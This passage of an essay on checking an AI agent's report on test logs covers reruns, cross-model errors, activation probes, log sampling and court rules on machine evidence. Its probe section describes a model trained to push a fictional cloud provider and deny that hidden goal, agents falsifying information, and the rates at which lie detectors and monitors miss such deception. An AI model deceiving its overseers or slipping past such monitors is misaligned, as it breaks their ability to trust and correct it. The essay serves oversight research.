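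The 0.8 per cent figure is too low if 0.3 is an average over details that recur at different rates. Suppose half of the invented details recur with probability 0.05 and the other half with probability 0.55. The average is still 0.3, but 4.6 per cent of the details would survive four reruns, nearly all of them from the more repeatable half. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) explains why agreement between reruns is weaker evidence than it looks. Every answer comes from the same model, so the answers share any systematic mistake, and taking more of them doesn't average it away.

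Temperature also affects how often reruns agree. In the earlier example of a close choice between "clean" and "suspicious", the chance that four reruns would all give "clean" is 42 per cent at a temperature of 0.7 and 87 per cent at 0.3. An operator who lowers the temperature to make reports steadier therefore also makes their mistakes harder to find by rerunning.

Whether an error is systematic depends partly on what the reruns keep the same. If the prompt's wording makes the agent treat the failure in log 212 as harmless, repeating the prompt will probably repeat the error, but rewording it might not. If the software truncates long sessions, loading each log into its own session could solve the problem. Changing the order of the logs may expose errors that depend on where a log comes in the sequence. An overseer with a budget for five reruns will usually learn more by changing something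 each time than by repeating the same request.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) test such changes in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, changing the structure of the prompt, for instance by shuffling the options, changed the answers to more than half of the questions but hardly affected overall accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the models were about as inaccurate but mostly repeated the same wrong answers. The check would therefore have worked much better on the medical questions. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that methods for detecting hallucinations mostly detect inconsistency, whether or not the answer is wrong.

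#### Stronger models and repeated errors

As models improve, repeated errors may make up a larger share of the errors that remain. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) asked models of different sizes the same questions and generated 15 extra answers to each question a model got wrong. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but the number of errors they repeated in all 15 stayed about the same or rose slightly.

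Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and a lower score means that the wrong answers looked more reliable than the right ones. This can happen because right answers sometimes vary a little, while the researchers selected the repeated errors because they did not vary at all.

*The Detectability Gap* (2026) separated "ghost" hallucinations, which return in the same form each time, from "flickering" ones, which change. It tested four models, including diffusion models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. Ghosts were harder to detect, whether by checking agreement between answers or by using signals recorded while the model generated a single answer. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, likewise warns that measures of spread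 can't catch confident, consistent errors, which can be caught only by comparing the answer with an authoritative source.

### Consistency that comes from training

A model's agreement with itself is evidence of truth only if it would be less likely to agree with itself when wrong. Training can remove that difference. Ganesh and colleagues give an example in which two versions of Llama 3 8B made the same mistake on a question about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, the base version changed its answer. The version further trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, every time. A rerun check would have flagged only the base version's answer.

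One example can't show that the extra training caused the difference, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that supports this explanation. That research found that models write less varied code than their training data contains, that training on human feedback makes this worse, and that changing the temperature or the prompt doesn't fix it. Developers have good reason to want consistent models, since customers dislike getting a different answer every time. But if training rewards agreement between answers without checking whether they are right, it also removes the variation needed to check an answer by asking again.

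*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a question about 85 per cent of the time. One AI system did so about 90 per cent of the time, and the other eight always did. The comparison measured how well models imitate survey respondents, not how accurate they are. But if a model always gives the same answer to a reworded question, whether it is right or wrong, its consistency is no evidence that it is right. The same consistency through hours of questioning would be more impressive in a human witness, though it might make a lawyer suspect rehearsal.

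### Asking a different model

A model from another developer was trained differently, but it may still repeat the first model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In another set, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

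The problem was worse in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 per cent. Some of the hardest questions depended on an official resolution that the prompt did not include. Almost every model got these wrong, just as every model would miss the failure in log 212 if given the same truncated file.

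*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors reduced a panel of nine AI judges to the equivalent of about two independent ones. A standard formula for the effective number of votes is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between them. With nine judges, a correlation of about 0.44 is enough to bring the effective number down to two. Adding more judges then helps very little, because with that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.3.

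Tan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in every answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6 per cent of cases. But their figure includes the questions that Llama got right, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. The two results are compatible, because

P(same error) = P(second model wrong) × P(same answer, if both are wrong)

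where both probabilities apply to questions that the first model got wrong. If the second model were wrong on 20 per cent of those questions and gave the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, it would repeat 12 per cent of the first model's errors. A second model is thus most useful when it is good at the task. Tan and colleagues got their best results by adding a larger model from a different family. They trained a detector on that model's activations as well as the first model's, which raised scores on repeated errors from between 0.69 and 0.86 to between 0.79 and 0.93. This requires access to activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, which few overseers have.

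For an overseer, disagreement between models is also more useful than a vote. On 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so almost every error would have shown up as a disagreement. But the models disagreed on about two-thirds of the questions, and someone would have had to check all of those. Two or three strong models would disagree less often, which would save work but leave more shared errors unnoticed.

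The second model should answer before it sees the first model's report. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model is more likely to be persuaded by another system's wrong answer if it already leans towards that answer. Of two sources with the same error rate, the one whose mistakes resemble the model's own can therefore do more harm. If the overseer shows the first report to a similar model and asks whether it is correct, agreement may mean only that both models lean towards the same mistake.

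### True reports that vary

Reruns also raise false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The software put these into separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day, so it wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

Summaries vary even more, because the writer has to choose what to include. Suppose the agent correctly mentions a certain minor error in 90 per cent of its reports. The chance that four reruns all mention it is 66 per cent, lower than the 81 per cent chance that all four repeat the systematic mistake about log 212. A reader who trusted only what appeared every time would be more likely to drop the true statement than the false one. Asking a direct question about each doubtful point is safer, because an omission then doesn't count as a contradiction.

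Long reports have a further problem because one invented claim makes the next more likely to be invented, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found. A claim that followed an unsupported one was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model tested and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters, although the larger model invented less overall. Follow-on inventions were nearly four times as common as the first inventions in a run, and their semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower. Once the first invention is in the context, later text builds on it and the model's uncertainty falls.

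These were small open models writing from memory, so the effect may differ in a large model with the logs in its context. But the finding is a good reason to rerun a report from the beginning. If the overseer regenerates only one doubtful paragraph and keeps the text above it, the new paragraph may agree with the old one because both follow from the same earlier mistake.

### Being right once and being right every time

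*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer correctly, whereas most benchmarks count how often a model is right on a single try. It has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and each family is built from a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.

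The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Across all 18 models, the rate of succeeding at least once in a family was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the rate of succeeding consistently.

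Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four independent tries all right only 89 per cent of the time. The questions were also selected because models get them wrong, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for text logs. But each test was a single question, while an agent reviewing 400 logs has to keep the same standard throughout a long session, and even at 97 per cent accuracy per log it would misjudge about 12 of them.

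The five best models succeeded at least once in every family, so they had the basic ability. Many of their mistakes should therefore show up as differing answers when someone repeats or rewords the question, which is encouraging for this kind of check. It is less encouraging for spot checks of the agent, because the agent may answer the overseer correctly about one log and still have misjudged another that is almost identical.

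## Opening the sources, the logs and the model itself

If the software cut off log 212 before the failure, the agent may give the same wrong verdict in every rerun, but anyone who reads the whole log can see the mistake. The log is part of the underlying record, which consists of the source documents, logs, prompts, drafts and model version that went into a report. Most readers can open the sources that a report cites, and some can get the prompt or a list of the agent's actions, but very few people outside the developer can examine a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations. Examining the less accessible parts takes more resources and doesn't always reveal more about the error in question.

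### How machines can mislead

American courts were relying on breath testers, DNA software and satellite maps long before language models. In one immigration case, Google Earth placed a pin north of the Mexican border at coordinates that an officer had entered, while the defendant insisted that the arrest took place in Mexico. The appeals court accepted that the pin would have been classic hearsay if a person had placed it, but it admitted the map because a machine had. The legal scholar Andrea Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), argues that such output can be as untrustworthy as a person's statement, and describes three "black box dangers":

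- **Falsehood by design:** Engineers can program a machine to report falsely, as some at Volkswagen did with emissions software. A machine can also learn to mislead. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that showed the others where it was.
- **Inarticulateness:** The output may be accurate but easy to misread. A thermometer in front of an air duct measures the air from the duct, and a reader may take this for the temperature of the room.
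- **Analytical error:** The machine may reach a wrong result because of a bug, a poor assumption, unrepresentative training data or a bad input. A breath tester can overestimate blood alcohol if the suspect has just vomited, because it picks up alcohol left in the mouth.

These dangers roughly correspond to a human witness's problems of sincerity, narration and perception, and any of them could explain the four missed failures.

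Some courts and lawyers treat the programmer as the real author of a machine's output. Roth disagrees, because someone who designs a breath tester hasn't observed any particular driver's breath. The programmer may be a useful witness, but questioning the programmer doesn't test the machine.

Machine evidence is often more accurate than human testimony, so Roth does not want courts to exclude it as a rule. She proposes testing standards for the software, access to the machine before trial, disclosure of its earlier results, and a reliability test for the machine itself as well as the expert who presents its output. Courts could also warn juries about particular weaknesses or require a matching result from a second machine. She also suggests questioning machines that can answer, to clear up ambiguities and pose hypotheticals, though she thinks an oath would add nothing.

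In *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, Welton (2024) considers which kind of access suits which machine. The options are disclosure of the source code, wider discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), direct access to the machine, and live testimony from the people who built or operated it. Welton argues that lawyers with little money should choose among these according to how the machine works, because an expensive review of the wrong material may reveal nothing.

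### Sources, inputs and actions

The easiest check is to open what the report cites. In the running example, the overseer would open the two logs listed as failures and find that the report describes both correctly. This check can expose invented facts and wrong attributions but not omissions, because a report gives no citation for what it leaves out.

If the operator saved the exact text that the software sent to the model, the overseer can see what the agent had to work with. A simple program could compare the length of each of the 400 logs in that text with that of the original, and show within seconds whether log 212 was truncated. The saved prompt would also show how the operator defined a serious failure. But if the text contains all of log 212, the overseer still doesn't know why the agent called it clean.

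An agent that chooses its own files also needs a log of its actions, showing which files it opened, how far it read and what it searched for. If it searched for "error" and opened only the system logs containing that word, it would miss a failure recorded in other words, but the overseer could find the search in the action log. The action log can't show how the agent judged the text it read. Its written reasoning may help with that, although it can omit what led to the verdict.

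The record should also include earlier runs. Prosecutors can run DNA software on the same sample several times with different settings, and Roth suggests that the defence should receive all the results. Welton cites a New York case in which prosecutors disclosed the top 13 possible matches from a facial recognition search and withheld the other 230. Someone who commissions an AI-written report can similarly regenerate it until the conclusion suits them, and the final version will look like any other report.

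An operator can disclose only what it has kept, and some tools for writing police reports delete the AI's draft. People who want the input, the action log and the earlier runs therefore need to ask for them before the agent starts work.

### Whether having the report is enough

In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether a defendant who has all the reports can also have an interest in the data behind them. Turkish courts had convicted Yalçınkaya, a former teacher, of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was his use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkey's intelligence agency had obtained data from the app's server, apparently held it for many months before passing it to the judicial authorities, and concluded that only members of the organisation used the app. Yalçınkaya received the reports that the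 courts relied on but not the raw data.

The Court had no sufficient reason to doubt that Yalçınkaya had used ByLock, because phone and internet records from other sources also indicated that he had. But his conviction also depended on the claim that only members used the app, which those records could not prove. Yalçınkaya pointed out that anyone could download it from public app stores or websites until early 2016. The agency itself mentioned more than 100,000 downloads from Google's store in its report.

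The Court held that the defendant still had an interest in the data the authorities had used to produce the reports, even though he had access to the reports themselves. The data might have helped him challenge the evidence or even clear his name, and the prosecution alone could not decide what was relevant.

This right has limits. A state may need to protect national security or other people's rights, and disclosing a huge mass of electronic data in full may be neither possible nor necessary. But a court that allows the state to withhold evidence must compensate for the disadvantage to the defence. The Turkish courts gave no reason for withholding the data and did not respond to the request for an independent examination or to other objections about reliability. The appeal court had asked for the content of Yalçınkaya's messages but ruled before it arrived. When the defence cannot test evidence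 directly, the European Court of Human Rights expects judges to apply "the most searching scrutiny" themselves.

The Court found by 16 votes to 1 that Turkey had violated the right to a fair trial, according to its press release *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). About 8,500 similar applications were pending at the time, according to its notice *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023). The Court later found that Turkey had violated the fair-trial rights of another 239 people in the same way, according to Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025).

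An overseer who checks only the two failures listed in the agent's report makes a mistake similar to the Turkish courts', because the decision depends on the other 398 logs. If the company won't release those logs because they contain customers' data, the overseer can ask for a written reason and have an independent examiner read the logs, since a second summary from the company would not be a substitute.

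### Rerunning with changed inputs

If the overseer has the original input and the exact model version, they can change one thing and rerun the model to see whether the verdict changes. This lets them test a possible cause of the verdict, rather than check whether repeated answers disagree, as in an ordinary rerun. Roth compares the method to asking an expert witness hypothetical questions, and Welton calls it "tinkering".

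Since the model draws its words partly at random, the overseer has to run each version several times. The effect of a change is

effect = p(clean | original input) − p(clean | changed input)

where each p is the share of runs in which the agent calls the log clean. Suppose the agent calls the truncated log 212 clean in 19 of 20 runs, but calls the full log clean in only 3 of 20. The effect is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, so truncation is very probably the main cause. If the second figure were 18 of 20, the overseer could try a different definition of failure in the prompt.

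This gives better evidence about the cause than the agent's own explanation, but it shows what usually produces the verdict and can't prove what happened in the original run. The original session may also have had 211 other logs in its context, and the model may behave differently with only one. If the provider has withdrawn that version of the model, a rerun tests a different system.

Welton also suggests testing machines on cases where the right answer is known. The overseer could take 20 logs that people have confirmed as clean, insert a serious failure into each, and mix them in with others. If the agent catches 8 of the 20, its catch rate is 40 per cent. The two failures in its report would then suggest a total of about

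2 / 0.4 = 5

which is close to the true number, 6. With so few failures the estimate is very rough, and it will be too low if the planted failures are easier to spot than the real ones. But it would warn the overseer that the agent had probably missed some, and nobody would have to read the 398 logs.

Welton thinks direct access is usually cheaper than reviewing source code and suits trained models particularly well, but owners often restrict it. Roth reports that the maker of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, let defendants use it only for a limited time, with other restrictions and without the source code.

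### What source code has revealed

TrueAllele and its competitor STRmix analyse samples that contain DNA from several people. They calculate a likelihood ratio,

LR = P(DNA data | suspect contributed) / P(DNA data | suspect did not contribute)

and a high value counts against the suspect. The result depends on choices such as when to treat a faint signal as noise and how often to expect contamination. Defendants have asked for the code to check these calculations, and the makers have typically replied that it is a trade secret or that the published method is enough.

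American courts have usually sided with software makers that want to keep their code secret. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court rejected the argument that the right of confrontation requires makers to disclose the code. But in *State v. Pickett* (2021), public defenders in New Jersey obtained access to TrueAllele's code. It has about 170,000 lines, and Welton cites a defendant who needed $15,000 to have it reviewed.

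Code review has found errors. In 2016, a defence expert discovered some in a New York DNA tool after obtaining its code. STRmix's creators have had to disclose several coding errors, one of which affected 60 cases in Queensland. Roth notes that this error generally changed the match statistics by no more than a factor of ten, which may matter little when the statistic is in the billions but a great deal when it is near the threshold. In 2015, the FBI discovered that another program, PopStats, had contained an error since 1999, with implications for thousands of cases. Welton thinks disclosing the code may have been what was needed to find such errors.

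Most defects that reviewers find don't affect the result. An expert who examined the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester used in New Jersey, documented 19,500 errors but thought only nine could affect a reading. He couldn't say with reasonable certainty that any of them had produced a false reading, so the reviewing court saw no reason to exclude the results. The state's supreme court did require changes to the software, so the review helped later drivers more than those who had already taken the test.

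Code review is less useful when two programs work as intended but rest on different assumptions. In *People v. Hillary*, a New York case from 2016, TrueAllele and STRmix gave different results on whether the defendant was a likely contributor to the same DNA mixture. According to Roth, the district attorney had kept looking until she found a system that included him. STRmix's creator had chosen to treat any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive, a judgement that can't be settled by searching for bugs. No one can look up the correct ratio either, because it depends on the assumptions. Roth suggests that courts could require a second program to produce the same result, which would have ended the case before trial. That safeguard would be weaker for language models, since different models often make the same mistakes.

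#### Programs that learn

The code of a program like PopStats contains the rules that produce the result, but a trained model's rules are in its weights, and its code mostly describes how it learns them. Welton gives the example of facial recognition, which is notoriously inaccurate for Black and Asian faces, mainly because white faces dominate the training photographs. A reviewer could read every line of the program without finding that cause.

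People challenging a report can instead ask for the system's error rates, as Welton's opening case shows. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania used a report from ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots by sound, to show that Angelo Weeden had fired twice. The appeals court rejected his claim that he had a right to confront the report, partly because a computer had generated it and it had no individual author. Welton argues that the court could have given Weeden the system's error rates. One police station in Massachusetts had reported that ShotSpotter worked less than half of the time.

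Disclosing the code is even less informative for a language model. The program that runs the model is much the same whatever the task, and nobody can find the reason for calling log 212 clean by reading billions of weights. The weights are still worth having because an outside expert can use them to rerun the exact version of the model after the provider has withdrawn it.

The agent also relies on ordinary software that selects the logs, shortens them to fit the context and inserts them into the prompt. This code follows explicit rules and may be only a few hundred lines long. If it cut off log 212, a competent reviewer could find the line responsible. An overseer who can get only one piece of code should therefore usually ask for this software rather than the model's code.

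### Reading the model's activations

Anyone with the weights can also record the model's activations while it answers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such recordings, for instance to distinguish true statements from lies. The simplest kind calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations at one point in the text, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. If p is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the statement. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest statements, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

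Probes can make follow-up questions more useful. The overseer's software adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No". The difference between the two probe scores indicates whether the model had lied. The overseer doesn't have to trust the model's answer, because the software supplies both answers and the probe reads only the activations.

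#### Detection rates and false alarms

In the best-known result from 2025, a probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. *Did you lie?* found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 per cent.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested whether probes could catch agents that falsified information while working with tools under pressure. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe used the activations of a small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. An outsider can do this without access to Gemini's internals, but the probe can only pick up signs of deception that appear in the transcript.

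In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more powerful probes on 163,016 transcripts, the largest collection so far. In one experiment, they trained a model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. The model did this only when its instructions labelled the customer "enterprise" rather than "free". The researchers then tested whether a probe could identify the denials as false.

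| What the probe had to catch | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lies, 2025 result as corrected in *Did you lie?* | 73.2% | 1% |
| Falsification by agents, *AgentDecept* | 56.8% | 2% |
| The same, with a stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% |
| Denials of a hidden goal to enterprise customers, Hollinsworth and colleagues | 94% | 2% |
| The same denials to free customers | 2% | 2% |

The result in the last row is no better than flagging answers at random. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free customers, and that this persona may not "believe" it has the goal. An overseer who tested the model only in that persona would get a reassuring result from a probe that works well elsewhere.

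The *AgentDecept* probe missed more than four-fifths of the falsified runs at the stricter threshold, despite a near-perfect AUROC of 0.979. Its false-alarm rates are also per conversation turn. If each turn had an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest run of 20 turns would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one.

Lie detectors can also be weak on spontaneous lies. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated prompted lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9 per cent of a smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 per cent of a larger model's. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle. Training data may be another reason. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes and describes several that were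 trained on lies the model had been told to tell or that researchers had written for it.

#### What probes add to questioning

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on eight other models, including seven on which earlier probes had done badly in *Did you lie?*. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them and 0.63 for the worst. Larger training sets and better designs have therefore helped a great deal, although the two studies used different measures.

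A much simpler method, which requires no trained probe, did as well on these hidden goals. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to admitting and denying a lie. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. So an overseer who can get token probabilities from the provider may learn about as much from a well-chosen yes-or-no question as from a probe.

Probes had a clearer advantage in monitoring agents that pursued a hidden side task. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe on each of three large models flagged more of the harmful steps than either this simple method or a second model reading the transcript. On one of the three, the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than the second model did. Probes also took far less computation to run, so a company could feasibly check every action.

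#### Why honest errors escape

These probes look for what Hollinsworth and colleagues call a knowing falsehood. A model M, given the context C, states a knowing falsehood when it asserts a statement s and

Bel_M(¬s | C)

which means that it believes s to be false. Whether s really is false doesn't matter. A model that says something true while believing it to be false has still told a knowing falsehood, and one that sincerely repeats an error has not.

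The researchers write that probes "can only be as accurate as the model's own belief". If the software cut off log 212, the agent received only the clean part. Its activations when it writes "clean" should look much like those for a log that really is clean, so the probe has no conflict to detect between what the agent believes and what it reports. The same is true if the agent saw the failure but sincerely judged it harmless. A probe could help only if the agent had recognised a serious failure and reported the log as clean anyway.

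An unflagged statement may therefore be true, sincerely wrong, or a lie that the probe missed. According to *Did you lie?*, lie detectors could plausibly serve as one auditing tool among many, but current methods are far from being able to support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 per cent confidence.

### How many logs to reread

Reading the logs in full can expose a missed failure whatever its cause. Suppose the overseer picks n of the N logs called clean at random, and k of the N contain failures. The chance that the sample includes at least one failure is

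P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, N is 398 and k is 4. For a sample of 50, the formula gives

P = 1 − (348 × 347 × 346 × 345) / (398 × 397 × 396 × 395) ≈ 0.42

The overseer could spend days reading 50 logs and still have a 58 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that a sample includes a failure is 69 per cent with 100 logs, 85 per cent with 150, and 95 per cent with 210, which is more than half of the total.

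These figures also depend on the reader recognising every failure. If the reader has an 80 per cent chance of spotting each one, the chance of finding at least one in 50 logs falls from 42 to about 35 per cent.

Finding all four is much harder. A sample of 210 logs includes all of them only about 8 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance would require sampling 393 of the 398. But finding one missed failure is enough to disprove the report's main claim. The overseer can then work out why the agent missed it and look for other logs with the same problem.

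In practice the overseer doesn't know k, but can work out which values a clean sample makes unlikely. If the agent had missed 21 failures, a random sample of 50 logs would contain none of them about 5.5 per cent of the time. With 22 missed failures, the figure falls just below 5 per cent. Fifty clean logs are therefore fairly good evidence against 22 or more missed failures, but very weak evidence against four.

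The other records can make the reading more efficient. Suppose the saved inputs show that the software truncated 80 of the 398 logs. If truncation caused all four failures, reading 50 of those 80 logs at random would give a 98 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If the failures had a different cause and were all in the other 318 logs, the same 50 would include none. The overseer could allow for both possibilities by reading 40 truncated logs and 10 of the others, again chosen at random. The chance of including a failure would then be 94 per cent if all four were in the truncated logs and 12 per cent if all four were in the others.

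## Questioning a person in place of the machine

An overseer who cannot read hundreds of logs may still be able to question somebody about them. In the running example, the company could send the engineer who set up the agent or the manager who approved its report. Either could answer questions under oath, but neither has read log 212. American courts face a similar problem when a prosecutor offers a machine's output as evidence. They can require a person to testify about it, test how reliable the machine is, or admit the output without doing either.

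### Why machine output usually escapes confrontation

An analyst who certifies a blood-alcohol level for a prosecution normally has to testify, but if the figure comes straight from a machine, most American courts hold that the defendant has no right to confront anyone about it. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court held that raw data from laboratory machines were not "statements" and that the machines were not "declarants" (people who make statements). *United States v. Moon* (2008) took the same view of instrument readouts, asking how anyone could cross-examine a gas chromatograph, which separates the chemicals in a sample. California's highest court agreed in *People v. Lopez* (2012).

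*Human Confrontation* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Welton's summary of the three grounds on which courts rely: machines are not "witnesses" in the constitutional sense; other rules, such as authentication, deal with reliability; and nobody can cross-examine a machine. Authentication requires a party to show that an item is what the party claims.

The first ground depends on what "witness" means. *Crawford* took its definition from an 1828 dictionary, and Coleman points out that the same dictionary also defined a witness as something that furnishes evidence or proof. The second ground is hard to reconcile with *Crawford*, which rejected reliability as a substitute for cross-examination. The third is the strangest, because it means the court excludes a report when its human analyst refuses to answer questions but admits one written by a machine that cannot answer any.

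These decisions made more sense for the instruments the judges were considering than they do for AI-written reports. A chromatograph produces a number, and most of what can go wrong comes from how somebody collected, labelled and prepared the sample. An AI-written report contains choices about what to include and how to describe it. A person used to make those choices and could be questioned about them. Justice Liu, who dissented in *Lopez*, warned that courts could gradually bring back trial by written accusation "through machines instead of magistrates".

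Other judges have had doubts. In 2013, a court in Washington, D.C., called it "too simplistic" to treat DNA profiles as raw machine data. In the Pennsylvania gunshot-detection case, Justice Wecht wrote separately that using the ShotSpotter report as evidence undermined every interest that confrontation protects. The U.S. Supreme Court has not decided the question.

Outside the Constitution, the main protection is Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires a party to show that an expert's methods are reliable. The rule also covers any AI tool the expert used, but it does not clearly apply when the witness is not an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who ran the program but cannot explain it. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to these rules.

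The committee thinks the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what somebody else told them, probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". An AI-written report can therefore fall outside the confrontation right, the hearsay rule and the expert rule, in the first two cases partly because nobody can question its author.

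### Proposed Rule 707

The committee responded by proposing a new rule. Law360 quotes the early 2025 text, which would let a court admit "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert only if it met the reliability requirements of Rule 702. The rule would apply if the evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. It exempted the output of "basic scientific instruments", with "basic" later changed to "simple".

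After the committee published the draft in August 2025, it held two public hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Only three supported the rule without reservation, while 27 supported it subject to revisions and 27 opposed it.

Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad because it could cover emails and faxes. Others questioned whether there was a problem to solve. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported finding no case, as of January 2026, in which a party had tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be right, because courts rarely publish decisions about evidence that nobody challenges.

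The most awkward objection was that the rule might backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, supported the committee's aims but argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Several commenters feared that the rule would let AI output reach a jury with no expert.

#### The May 2026 redraft

The committee considered three new versions in May 2026. The first required an expert to show the judge that the system was reliable. The second made this the normal requirement but allowed exceptions. The third also required an expert at the trial itself, so that there would always be a witness to cross-examine.

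Members preferred the second version. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires the party offering the evidence to show that it

1. will help the judge or jury,
2. is based on sufficient facts or data,
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods, and
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give its opponent fair notice.

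Under the draft commentary, judges should ask whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. They should also find out what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. An expert can overcome that finding by describing the training and producing studies that show a low error rate. Nobody can work out a language model's reasoning from its weights, so the expert's case would depend almost entirely on those studies.

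Under this version, an expert who persuades the judge doesn't have to appear before the jury. Andrea Roth, who attended the meeting as a guest, assumed the expert might not always have to testify at the hearing before the judge either, since parties can already submit experts' conclusions in writing at such hearings. The jury might then receive the AI output with nobody to question about it. The commentary acknowledges that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern" and suggests that judges warn jurors that machines make mistakes. But a warning gives jurors no way to find the mistake, as the European Court recognised in Tahery's case.

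The rule would also miss many AI-written reports because it covers only evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It would cover a report on the 400 logs, since judging whether an AI system failed a test probably takes expertise, but not a summary of what three neighbours said about a fight, which anyone could have written.

#### Where the proposal stands

The U.S. Department of Justice told the committee that it would rather have no Rule 707. It regards AI evidence without an expert as a problem that has not yet arisen, and thinks judges can already require an expert where they need one. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, disagreed, saying that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but argued that if somebody feeds those contents into an AI tool that infers who the owner's key contacts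 are, the tool is doing an expert's work. Roth added that a judge could currently admit such an inference through a lay witness without examining its reliability, which she called untenable.

The committee unanimously postponed its decision until an October symposium with AI specialists and trial lawyers. The symposium was to consider whether the rule was needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. By late 2026 the outlook was worse, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

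### Hearsay, a human witness or a reliability test

#### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would change one definition and leave most of the rules alone. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces his abstract, in which he thinks American evidence law can mostly cope with AI because experts must already justify their tools and courts already deal with forgeries. But no rule squarely prevents a non-expert witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

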